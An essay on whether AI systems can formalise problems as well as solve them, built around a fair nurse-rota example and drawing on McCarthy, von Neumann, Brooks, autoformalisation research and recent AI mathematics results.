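# Whether AI systems can automate the formalisation of problems, not only their solutions

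## What formalising a problem involves

Formalising a problem means expressing it in a formal language, when someone has so far only stated it in ordinary words or felt it. A formal language is a notation with exact rules for which expressions are allowed and what each of them means, such as a programming language or a system of logic. Once a problem is written this way, a machine can work on it. A solver is a program that finds solutions to problems written in its input language. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that lets people write mathematics formally and checks every step of their proofs. An old claim in computing holds that machines will outdo people at any task that someone can state exactly. If that is right, people are left with stating the task, and it is an open question whether AI systems can do that too. Most current attempts use large language models (LLMs), which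 are neural networks that learn from text and produce text, including code and formal statements.

Suppose a hospital ward asks for a fair rota that divides four night shifts between two nurses, A and B. Each night shift causes A 1 unit of hardship and B 3, perhaps because B has a small child at home. There are five possible rotas, counting only how many nights each nurse works.

| Nights for A | Nights for B | A's hardship | B's hardship | Total |
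|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

If "fair" means the least total hardship, A works all four nights. If it means that the worse-off nurse should bear as little hardship as possible, A works three and B works one. If it means equal numbers of nights, they work two each, and B bears three times as much hardship as A. A solver can find each of these answers immediately, but it can't determine which definition the ward meant, and quite possibly nobody there had decided yet.

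All three readings are standard. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the discipline that builds mathematical models of decisions like this, traces concern for the worst-off to the philosopher John Rawls. It also describes alpha fairness, a family of criteria in which a single number α ranges from concern only for the total (α = 0) to concern only for the worst-off (α = ∞). Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, go through 19 criteria and report "no generally accepted method" for putting any sense of fairness into mathematics. Solving the resulting problem is rarely the obstacle, because when the other constraints are simple enough, 11 of the 19 criteria lead to linear programs, which solvers handle extremely well, and only one leads to a really hard problem. Alpha fairness covers many positions, but somebody still has to pick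 α, and Chen and Hooker find it unclear how to interpret that number in practice.

Asking the nurses what is fair only partly helps, because people can give one answer in the abstract and another about a specific case. Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, asked 51 health workers, nearly all of them in Germany, what fairness in shift scheduling meant to them. Twenty-five named equality alone, 11 need alone and 11 both, while four gave answers that fitted no category. The same people then rated the fairness of decisions in short descriptions of conflicts where two colleagues wanted the same day off. Decisions by need were rated fairest, at 5.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.57 for decisions by equality and 4.11 for decisions that rewarded past service. For A and B, equality would mean two nights each, while need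 would mean a rota that spares B.

### Six stages

Getting from the ward's trouble to a finished rota takes six kinds of work.

1. Picking the problem. The ward asked how to share out four nights. It could have asked how to need fewer of them, or what extra pay would make someone volunteer.
2. Settling what the request leaves open. "A fair rota" is an underspecified request, one that several different formal problems would fit. Apart from the meaning of "fair", somebody must decide whether last month's nights count and whether B's child is a reason.
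3. Fixing the success test, a procedure that takes a proposed solution and returns a verdict on whether, or how well, it solves the problem. Even "go easy on the worse-off nurse" could become the smallest worst burden or the smallest gap between the two burdens.
4. Choosing a representation and writing the problem in it. One whole number, A's nights, is enough here. A real rota needs a variable for every nurse, day and shift.
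5. Checking that the formal statement says what the person meant. That property is faithfulness.
6. Solving.

The first five stages make up formalisation in the broad sense. They usually produce a specification, which is a formal statement of what a solution must achieve, not how. A specification is sound if it rejects no correct solution and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. Much research on autoformalisation (formalisation by a computer) begins at stage four, with a problem that somebody has already stated in full.

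Real projects don't follow these stages in numbered order, and people dispute how far the stages can be separated at all. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes how a human team formalised nurse scheduling at a Japanese hospital with about 760 nurses in 19 wards. The team showed head nurses a standard model for Japanese hospitals and revised it on their advice. For about a year they then generated rotas every four weeks for the obstetrics and gynaecology wards, asked what was unacceptable or odd in them, and revised the model again. At the start, the head nurses could state much of what they knew. The rest often came out only when they saw something wrong in a computed rota.

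The Yamanashi team call their formulation "inherently incomplete", and they built editing tools so that a head nurse can correct a rota by hand. When the system was tried in six wards, most of the complaints concerned the modelling. The team added a rule that spreads workloads evenly, which is roughly what "fair" means in the ward example, only after nurses had commented on rotas made without it. This evidence comes from one hospital and from the system's own builders, but they probably had little reason to exaggerate complaints about their model.

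Two details from Yamanashi show how choices that look technical can be decisions about what people want. When a rota exceeds a limit that it ought to respect but may break, such as how many shifts of one kind a nurse should work, the model adds a penalty proportional to the square of the excess. One nurse two shifts over her limit therefore adds the same penalty as four nurses who are each one shift over, which is a judgement about fairness. The model also includes a switch that lets the solver break some strict requirements, because 60% of the team's test cases, built to resemble the hospital's real ones, had no rota that met them all. Deciding which requirements should give way belongs to stage two, even if the question comes up only when the solver fails.

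### McCarthy's test

The success test has a long history in computer science. John McCarthy's *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956) calls a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may run forever on a wrong one. For example, if the problem is to find an input on which a program stops, one can test an input by running the program, which will eventually stop if the input is correct and run forever if it is not. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, has practically the same definition.

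McCarthy argued that all such problems have the same form. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can carry out any test of this kind, so solving a well-defined problem means finding an input for which the function computed by a given machine produces a wanted output. On the ward, the function takes a rota and returns "yes" if no other rota has a lower total hardship, and the task is to find a rota that gets a "yes".

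Trying every candidate is a general method that will find a solution whenever one exists, though it may never stop if none does. For two nurses and four nights, this means checking five rotas. For 30 nurses and ten kinds of shift, a typical ward at Yamanashi, there are 10^840 ways to fill in four weeks before any rule eliminates any. McCarthy compared the method to looking for a proof by going through all possible English essays in some order, and most of his paper is about how to do better.

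The definition takes the test for granted. "Find a fair rota" is not well-defined, while "find the rota with the least total hardship" is, and McCarthy's theory begins after somebody has replaced the first with the second. In his last remark, he conceded that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined, such as those where answers are more or less satisfactory and nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. Drawing up a full hospital rota is close to this kind of problem. People who face such problems often settle for a test that scores each answer, and look for a high score. When they use the score to train a system or guide a search, they call the test a reward function.

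In a 1982 commentary, McCarthy added that his methods worked backwards from the test without using common-sense knowledge or facts about the particular domain, and that the idea had not seemed promising to him even at the time. The omission is serious for the ward, because the head nurses at Yamanashi contributed this kind of knowledge and needed it to say what the test should be.

### Meaning the same thing

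*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 papers on mathematics, logic, planning and knowledge representation and proposes a definition to cover them all. The definition uses an informal language L_i, a formal reasoning language L_f and a criterion of semantic equivalence E, which provides the standard for checking a formalisation. Formalisation transforms an expression from a domain-specific part of L_i into a well-formed and valid expression of L_f that is equivalent to the original according to E. Autoformalisation is the same transformation when a computing system performs it automatically.

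For the rota, L_i is English, or the part of it that people use to talk about shifts, and L_f is the solver's input language. E is the condition under which the request and the model count as meaning the same. Because formal languages tend to express less than informal ones, E usually requires the model to preserve only the aspects of meaning that matter for the task. A rota model can leave out the nurses' names, for example, but not the fact that nights are harder on B, unless the ward meant equal numbers.

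That "unless" shows a limit of the definition. Mensfelt and colleagues allow one informal expression to have several correct formalisations, which may differ in names, structure or level of abstraction. The three readings of "fair" differ in what they recommend, and at most one of them is what the ward meant, though all three fit its words. The definition is clearest when the words already settle what is meant, as in a well-written mathematics problem. For a vague request, somebody must finish stage two before there is anything definite for E to compare.

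A computer cannot simply evaluate E, because one side of the comparison is a meaning in ordinary language. Mensfelt and colleagues therefore add a validation criterion V, a "computable approximation of E" that people can use in practice. A formalisation can satisfy either criterion without satisfying the other.

V can pass a model that fails E. One project in their review translated reasoning puzzles into logic and counted a translation as good if the prover then gave the right answer out of "true", "false" and "uncertain". With only three options, a wrong translation will sometimes give the right answer by luck. The same can happen with the rota. Suppose the ward wanted to minimise the worst burden, the machine wrote a model that minimises the gap between burdens, and V compares the result with a rota that the head nurse drew up by hand. Both criteria give three nights to A and one to B,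 so the model passes. Next month there are three nights to cover, and each night B works adds 4 units to B's burden. Minimising the worst burden now gives all three nights to A, for burdens of 3 and 0. The machine's model gives A two and B one, for burdens of 2 and 4, because that gap is smaller. The single test case could not reveal this error. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, used a related V, a comparison of optimal values, when they had LLMs write rota models from requests in words. The best methods matched the published optimum in 9 of 15 nurse rotas, and a measure of faithfulness remains future work.

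V can also fail a model that satisfies E. An early study of autoformalisation in mathematics scored formal statements by how closely their text resembled an expert's version. This method penalises a correct statement for being phrased differently, but barely penalises one misplaced symbol, which could change the meaning.

For narrow classes of problem the two can nearly coincide. When a system turns the description of a simple two-player game into a program, a checker can query every combination of moves and compare the payoffs with the right ones. But somebody has to write a new checker for each class of games. In general, Mensfelt and colleagues think, a fully formal and automatic check of E "appears impossible even in principle", since what people mean is informal. This rules out a proof of faithfulness, but not a machine that judges faithfulness as well as a careful person does, and they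 leave open whether training could produce one. Today people do most of the checking, and one remedy they favour is a system that asks its user questions along the way.

### What "automate" can mean

Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI can automate formalisation, because they may use the word for very different divisions of labour.

An LLM may draft the model while a person approves it. It writes one model for the ward, or writes all three and points out that they differ, and the head nurse chooses. This saves labour at stage four and leaves the judgement with the nurse, but it assumes that she can tell a good draft from a bad one without too much work. The Yamanashi team found that reviewing a computed rota takes a lot of time and that people often underestimate how much. The hundred or so logical rules behind a rota are far harder for a nurse to read than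 the rota itself.

Alternatively, the machine may both draft and check the model. Ward staff say what they want, answer any questions, and get a rota whose model none of them has looked at. The result then depends on how close the machine's V is to the ward's E.

In the most demanding sense of formalising a problem, the machine also decides what should be wanted. This takes no special ability. A machine goes from drafting and checking to deciding whenever a request leaves something open and it fills the gap without asking. For example, a system that is asked for "a fair rota" and simply returns two nights each has decided what counts as fair.

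There is some evidence on how LLMs would fill this gap. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that most of the LLMs it tested call an envy-free division, in which nobody would rather have another person's share, fair more often than people do, and call divisions that meet other standards fair less often. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, found that LLMs differed from people mainly in how they treated equitability, under which everyone values their own share equally. Those LLMs chose an equitable division only when it was also envy-free. In the rota, the two standards conflict. If A works three nights and B works one, the division is equitable, at 3 units of hardship each, but A would rather have B's share. Two nights each is envy-free but leaves B with 6 units of hardship and A with 2. Both studies concern sharing things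 people want, so it is only a guess that LLMs would lean towards two nights each.

Matching people's preferences better would solve only part of this problem. In the study by Uhde and colleagues, some participants read about conflicts that a system had decided, and others read about conflicts that the two colleagues had settled together at the system's request. Participants rated the joint decisions 4.84 for fairness on a seven-point scale, and the system's decisions 4.33. This is modest evidence, because the difference is only half a point and the cases were imagined. But if the effect is real, a machine could pick the same rota that A and B would have agreed on, and they would still think it less fair than if they had agreed on it themselves.

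## The claim that computers win at any formalised task

The claim that machines will outdo people at any task someone can state exactly is an old one. A mathematician made a careful early version of it and also saw where it might fail. A more recent version is bolder. If the claim is false, people will still solve some of these problems as well as state them.

### A lecture from 1948

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann compared computing machines with the nervous system. He relied on a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised nerve cells. Each cell has a threshold of 1 or 2 and receives excitatory and inhibitory inputs. It sends out a pulse, after a fixed delay, if no inhibitory input pulses and the number of excitatory inputs that pulse together reaches the threshold.

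Suppose one line pulses when nurse A is on duty, another pulses when nurse B is, and a hospital ward needs a signal whenever exactly one of them is there. One box has threshold 1, with A's line exciting it and B's inhibiting it, so it fires when A is on duty without B. A second box has the two lines swapped, so it fires when B is on duty without A. Both feed a third box of threshold 1, which fires if either of them did. The three boxes match the parts of the sentence "A and not B, or B and not A", with the third box serving as the "or". As von Neumann put it, McCulloch and Pitts showed that some finite network can produce any behaviour that a person can define strictly and unambiguously in a finite number of words.

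Von Neumann concluded that a finite network can perform any function that can be described completely and exactly. He regarded the converse as obvious, so the functions that can be described this way are the same ones that finite networks can perform. His conclusion answered an argument that was common then and still is, that the nervous system is too complicated for any mechanism to imitate. Some people named particular functions to prove this, but a complete description of such a function would show that a network can perform it.

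That left two problems. The network might be too big to build, and some behaviour might be impossible to describe in words. On the second, he thought that any single aspect of behaviour could be described, and that to deny this would be "a form of logical mysticism", but he was less sure about describing the whole. It is easy to say how an organism could recognise triangles with straight sides. The description grows longer as one adds triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their sides and triangles suggested only by shading, and perhaps it never gets a sharp boundary. Triangles are also a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, the general ability to see that two things are alike.

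Nobody could say whether a description of visual analogy would fill thousands of volumes or millions. Von Neumann thought the simplest description might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. In that case, the theorem would still be true but would not help an engineer, who would have to copy the brain's wiring to find out what to build.

### Kasparov's version

In *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, told the science writer Bennie Mols that people can encode anything they know how to do, and that machines will eventually do it better. He said that machines will never solve chess or Go, because there are too many possible moves, but that they become unbeatable because they stop making serious mistakes while people keep making them.

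Von Neumann started from a complete description of a task and concluded only that a machine can do it. Kasparov starts from know-how, assumes that a description will follow, and expects the machine to do the task better than humans.

Vanian (2018), in *Garry Kasparov Talks Artificial Intelligence, Deep Blue, and AlphaGo Zero*, reports Kasparov's view that only people can decide which problems a computer will solve, and that people must also judge when it has learned enough, since machines won't notice diminishing returns. The second claim is weak because a training program can stop itself when a million more games improve its play by less than a set threshold, although a person has to choose that threshold. Kasparov (2017), in *There’s No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, repeats that a machine can never think up new directions for AI to explore, but he gives no argument for this, and to Mols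 he said only that machines have instructions and humans have purpose.

*Leave it to the Machines* (Cardiff University, 2023), a philosopher's reply, points out that the tasks most valuable for people to do used to be largely the same as those computers could not do, and that this overlap is not guaranteed to last. Choosing questions may be excellent work for people and also something machines can learn to do.

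### What a machine can do in principle

"Computers win at any formalised task" could mean that machines can do any such task in principle, that they can do it with a practical amount of time and memory, or that they do it better than people.

Taken literally, the claim is false on the "in principle" reading. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Then one could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop. So H can't exist, even though its task can be stated exactly in one sentence.

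This does not contradict McCulloch and Pitts's theorem, which concerns finite networks. There are only finitely many programs of up to a thousand characters, so a finite table of the right answers exists, and so does a network that reproduces it. But there is no general method for producing such tables for longer and longer programs. Von Neumann's conclusion therefore holds for descriptions of a behaviour, which settle how the outputs follow from the inputs, but not for every exact description of a desired result.

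Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, apply the same kind of limit to mathematics. No program can correctly determine, for every statement, whether it can be proved from a set of axioms strong enough for present-day mathematics using the usual rules of logic. McCarthy's method of trying every candidate, for example, never ends if there is no proof. Dean and Naibo conclude that settling open questions will stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people. Because the limit applies to both, it can't show which is better. It also applies only to methods that must work for all statements, so it doesn't put any particular open problem out of reach.

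### What a machine can do in practice

The claim fails more often if it means that computers can do any formalised task with a practical amount of time and computing power. A perfect chess player would need to know the outcome of best play from every position, and nobody expects to compute that. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess generalised to larger boards, the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. For many scheduling problems, nobody has found a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

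These results concern the worst cases, and particular cases can be far easier than their size suggests. One of Dean and Naibo's examples is the puzzle of colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 a solver showed that this becomes impossible at 7,825. There are more than 10^2355 ways to colour the numbers up to that point, but the solver could rule them all out because one contradiction eliminates an enormous number of colourings.

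This kind of hardness is also a poor guide to how machines compare with people. No computer can work out perfect chess, yet computers beat every human player. For a long time, mathematicians were far better than machines at finding proofs, even though a machine could in principle find any proof that existed.

### Whether machines do it better

Logicians had formal languages for proofs by the end of the nineteenth century, and by 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist was proving theorems from a well-known logic book. In 1958, two of its creators, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Both tasks were completely formal. The first took computers 39 years. At the second, they long had only isolated successes, such as a program's 1996 proof that settled the Robbins problem,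 a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra. For about six decades, theorem proving was a counterexample to the idea that machines do better once a task is formal.

Dean and Naibo examined three machine successes: the Robbins problem, the colouring puzzle, and an improved bound in combinatorics that involved an LLM. In their view, all three came from refined trial and error, and all three results were logically simple, in that a suitable finite object is enough to establish each one. They thought this pattern explained why foreseeable AI results would not count against their argument.

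Progress has been very fast since then. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024, according to *FrontierMath* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Epoch AI maintains a set of unpublished problems whose top tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The sets differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but errors in the first set could explain only a small part of the rise.

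Still, mathematicians wrote the Tier 4 problems and knew the answers, so open problems are a better test of whether machines can do what people have not. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. Each problem is stated in Lean, and a system has one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove it in Lean.

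Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with bigger budgets, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single attempt per problem probably understates what the system can do. The requirement to write everything in Lean also makes the test harder. The proof of an earlier AI result on an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the prose version could cite.

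By 29 October 2026 the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it does not measure any one system's performance. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, and AI companies have generally disclosed little about how many attempts such results take. Even so, the change within a year is large. In January, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that AI tools could solve one or two per cent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports. He warned that many of those problems had never had serious attention. Bloom's selection was meant to exclude such problems, and a quarter of the problems in it were solved within three months.

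The most famous case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a function that encodes the distribution of the prime numbers equals zero. Anthropic's LLM Claude failed in an early attempt to prove it but raised the share of zeros known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day later.

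This proof doesn't fit Dean and Naibo's pattern. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that every whole number has a certain property, so no single finite example could establish it. Their theoretical point still holds, because no number of solved problems makes provability decidable. But the pattern of earlier successes held for only about two years as a guide to what AI would soon achieve.

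It is less clear that the Riemann proof shows a machine outperforming people. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and says that he himself found a substitute, a chain of transformations, for the step that fails for whole numbers. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not an expert in those parts of the argument. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof, and also mentions a rival human claim to a proof, made the same day. So a mathematician and a machine together did what mathematicians had not managed in over 160 years, and theorem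 proving can no longer serve as the standard counterexample. This doesn't establish that machines working alone beat mathematicians at every problem with a formal statement, and neither people nor machines had solved 51 of Bloom's 68 problems by the end of October.

In the Riemann case, at least, people had already formalised the problem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*) had written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, and the checkers compared Alpöge's theorem with that statement to confirm that he had proved the right thing.

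### Tasks for which nobody wrote the rules

The converse claim, that machines win only at tasks someone has formalised, seemed a good rule of thumb until about 2010. The economist David Autor gave an explanation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can recognise a face or follow a conversation without being able to say how. Programmers had to write down every step, so computers took over bookkeeping and routine clerical work, where people could state the rules, but made far less progress in cleaning, caring or persuading. Polanyi's observation is also the objection to Kasparov's starting point, since a person who can't say how they do something can't encode it.

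Autor saw two ways round the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough, as when they lay out a warehouse for its robots. Or they can let a machine infer the rules from examples. He was cautious about the second, because such a system might get the typical cases right and miss important exceptions.

The second way has succeeded on a scale that few expected in 2014. Kasparov's column describes how Google Translate learned from an enormous number of real sentences, without grammar rules. In systems of this kind, a neural network produces a translation, and a program measures how far it is from a human translation, then slightly adjusts each of the network's many numbers to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the translations are good. Image recognition systems learned in much the same way from photographs that people had labelled. LLMs learned to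 converse by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, followed by training on people's judgements of their answers.

A trained network is an exact description, because its numbers and the arithmetic that combines them determine the output for every input. In a sense, training has produced the formal account of vision that von Neumann doubted anyone could write. Much as he guessed, the account consists of the connections of a network, and people can't read it as a set of rules. No one yet knows whether a much shorter description exists.

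People did formalise something in each of these cases, though. For translation, they wrote a measure of how close an output comes to a human translation, and used it as a stand-in for good translation instead of writing rules for translating. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, builds on this difference. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes him as saying that the old kind of software "easily automates what you can specify", and the new kind what you can verify. By specifying, he means writing out the steps a program should take, and by verifying, he means having a test for success.

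In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy explains that a system can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make a lot of attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. Chess meets all three conditions. So does writing the ward's rota, once somebody has defined "fair", because a computer can score millions of rotas quickly. Defining "fair" meets none of them, because the ward can't repeat the same month a thousand times and nurses need time to find out whether they can accept a rota. The head nurses at Yamanashi could often check a rota against requirements they couldn't specify, but only slowly and by hand.

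This is close to McCarthy's definition of a well-defined problem, except that it also requires the test to be quick. But a quick test isn't enough. For decades, computers could check formal proofs but were poor at finding them. A chess program gets a result from every game, whereas a prover gets no reward to learn from until some of its attempts succeed. LLMs first trained on human mathematics could presumably get past that point.

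AI systems can also become good at a task that has no quick test. LLMs became good at conversation, which has no automatic test, largely by imitating people. Karpathy allows for this. He thinks a skill without a test has to come from imitation or from generalising from other training, and that it usually lags. Dubach writes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy expects everything to be automatable eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order. He may be right, but conversation was automated early, which suggests that a large supply of human examples can matter as much as a test.

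### The version that survives

If a computer can run a test of success many times with little compute, and at least some early attempts pass, machines will probably come to do better on that test than people. Machines have already done so in chess and Go and appear to be doing so in mathematics, but these cases are evidence for the claim, not a proof like McCulloch and Pitts's theorem. The claim doesn't specify when machines will overtake people, since a task can be formal for sixty years before machines are any good at it. Machines that do better than people may also still be far from perfect, or from solving every case.

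The claim also applies only to the test as written. A system that minimises total hardship will do so flawlessly even if the ward would call the result unfair. People no longer have to know the rules for doing a task before a machine can learn it, but they still have to supply a test or good examples. To do that, they must be able to tell a good solution from a bad one.

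## Whether specifying a problem can be separated from solving it

If people are to state problems while machines solve them, it must be possible to state a problem without solving it. If it isn't, someone who has no idea how to solve a problem may be unable to state it properly, and people will have to keep restating problems for a machine that only solves stated ones. A machine that is good at solving problems would then also have part of the ability needed to formalise them.

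### Facts and search

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world in a form from which the solutions to problems follow, and a heuristic part, which finds those solutions and decides what to do. For the hospital ward, the epistemological part would contain the four nights, the hardship that a night causes each nurse, and a definition of "fair". If "fair" means sparing the worse-off nurse, these facts already imply that A works three nights and B one, even if nobody has worked it out.

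To study representation alone, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". A person gives the program a plan and a proof that the plan will achieve the goal, and the program checks each step and acts if the proof is good. It needs an adequate representation but no ingenuity, because it never looks for a plan itself. McCarthy returned to the division in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) and listed advantages of treating the epistemological part separately. One practical advantage is that the same description of the ward's nurses and shifts could serve several different solvers. McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged that the two parts interact but set the interaction aside.

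Sorting is an example of a problem that can be specified without saying how to solve it. Suppose a program must put the numbers 7, 3, 7, 5 in order. The obvious specification, that no item in the output may be larger than the one after it, is sound but not complete, because an empty list meets it and a program that discarded every number would pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Only 3, 5, 7, 7 meets both conditions, whereas 3, 5, 7 would also pass if the number of times each item appears didn't have to match.

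Someone can write both conditions without knowing how to sort. Many programs meet them. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and slots each into place among those it has already ordered. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results. On a million items in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million, but both return the same list. Pavel Panchekha gives a similar example with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. He names seven ways to compute them, all of which satisfy the same specification.

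There is also a good reason not to let a program serve as its own specification. *Implementations as Formal Specifications*, a set of Northeastern University course notes, points out that such a program would be correct by definition, however badly it did its job. Its accidental features would also become compulsory. If a program that sorts nurses by years of service happened to list those with equal service alphabetically, every later version would have to do the same, even if nobody had wanted it.

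A specification can sometimes take the place of a program. McCarthy's method of trying every candidate needs only the test, though even ten different items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. In *Agile Specifications*, Rayside, Milicevic and colleagues explore an interpreter that runs a mixture of specification statements and ordinary instructions. As solvers improve, people can leave more of how to solve a problem to the machine.

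### Where Brooks drew the line

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) makes the best-known argument that deciding what to build is the hard part of software. Brooks distinguished essential difficulties, which lie in working out a complex set of interlocking concepts, from accidental ones, which come from expressing those concepts in a programming language and running them on a particular machine. Better languages and faster computers had already removed many accidental difficulties. Brooks argued that removing the rest could not make programmers ten times as productive unless those difficulties took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. If they took up half, removing them would only double productivity. He judged that the conceptual work already took most of the time, but gave no measurements to support this.

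Brooks called deciding precisely what to build the hardest single part of software development. Hoare (1996) considered the step from requirements to a specification the most crucial stage of a project, and thought that finding even one error there would justify all the effort. Both views suggest that the specification is a separate object that people can examine before the program exists.

Brooks, however, groups specification with designing the solution and testing the design as essential work, and separates all three from the labour of expression. He also thought that clients, even with an engineer's help, could not specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. His view therefore supports the importance of specification, but gives little support to the idea of finishing it before work on the solution begins.

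Brooks was sceptical that machines would generate programs from problem statements. He allowed exceptions such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem, many methods are known, and explicit rules determine which to choose, but he found it hard to imagine how this could extend to ordinary software. That doubt now looks mistaken, since LLMs write ordinary programs from prose descriptions. He could still be right about where the difficulty lies, because people using a system that writes code in seconds must still decide what to ask for.

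### The mutilated chessboard

In 1964, McCarthy proposed a puzzle as a hard case for theorem-proving programs. The goal is to remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares.

One way to formalise the domino puzzle is to list the possible placements of a domino. A full board has 56 horizontal and 56 vertical placements, and each missing corner rules out two, which leaves 108. Each placement has a variable that equals 1 if a domino lies there and 0 if not. For each square, the variables of the placements covering it must add up to 1. There are more than 10^32 ways to set the variables. A program that tries placements one after another will repeatedly reach dead ends without identifying the cause.

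If the squares are coloured as on an ordinary chessboard, opposite corners have the same colour, say white, so removing them leaves 32 black squares and 30 white ones. Each domino covers one black square and one white. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 of each, so no covering exists.

The chessboard puzzle partly supports the claim, often drawn from it, that stating a problem well is half of solving it. The colouring changes the puzzle's representation but not its specification, which is to cover every square exactly once. A person can write that specification without suspecting that the puzzle is impossible. In the six stages set out earlier, fixing the success test came before choosing a representation. The puzzle is much better evidence that the test can be separated from the solution than that the representation can be.

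How much the colours help also depends on the solver. Every domino covers exactly one black square, so adding up the conditions for all the black squares counts each domino once and gives a total of 32. Doing the same for the white squares gives 30. A program that solves systems of linear equations will find this contradiction almost at once from the list of placements, without being told about colours. For a solver that only combines "either this or that" statements about single placements, the shortest proof grows exponentially as the board gets larger. Someone who writes a problem down for a machine therefore benefits from knowing how the machine will try to solve it.

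McCarthy and Hayes called a representation epistemologically adequate if people can use it in practice to express the facts they have, and heuristically adequate if it can also express the reasoning that solves the problem. A language with words for squares and dominoes but none for colours or counting is epistemologically but not heuristically adequate, because it can describe the problem correctly but can't express the reasoning that solves it. McCarthy and Hayes called the idea of heuristic adequacy tentative and did not develop it.

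### Specifications that change during the work

In the chessboard example the success test stays the same, but in other problems it often changes as well. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued against the view that people should complete a specification before they start on the program. They gave two reasons and illustrated both with the controller for a machine that routes packages.

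Solving a problem can change its specification for two reasons. The first is that the available technology may not be able to meet the specification. For example, a specification may put no limit on the height of a stack, a pile of data in which a program adds and removes items at the top. If programmers store the stack in an array, a fixed-size block of memory, it can overflow, so they have to add a limit to the specification. The second reason is that a solution may suggest a useful addition to the specification. Programmers who need a search command for a text editor might reuse an existing pattern-matching routine that accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any text. Once they see that they could offer wild cards to users without extra work, they may add them to the specification.

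Both observations are surely correct, but they concern the order of the work. After each change there is still a specification, separate from the program, that someone can check the program against. A stack with a maximum height is a valid formal problem. So specifying and solving can remain different activities even if people have to alternate between them.

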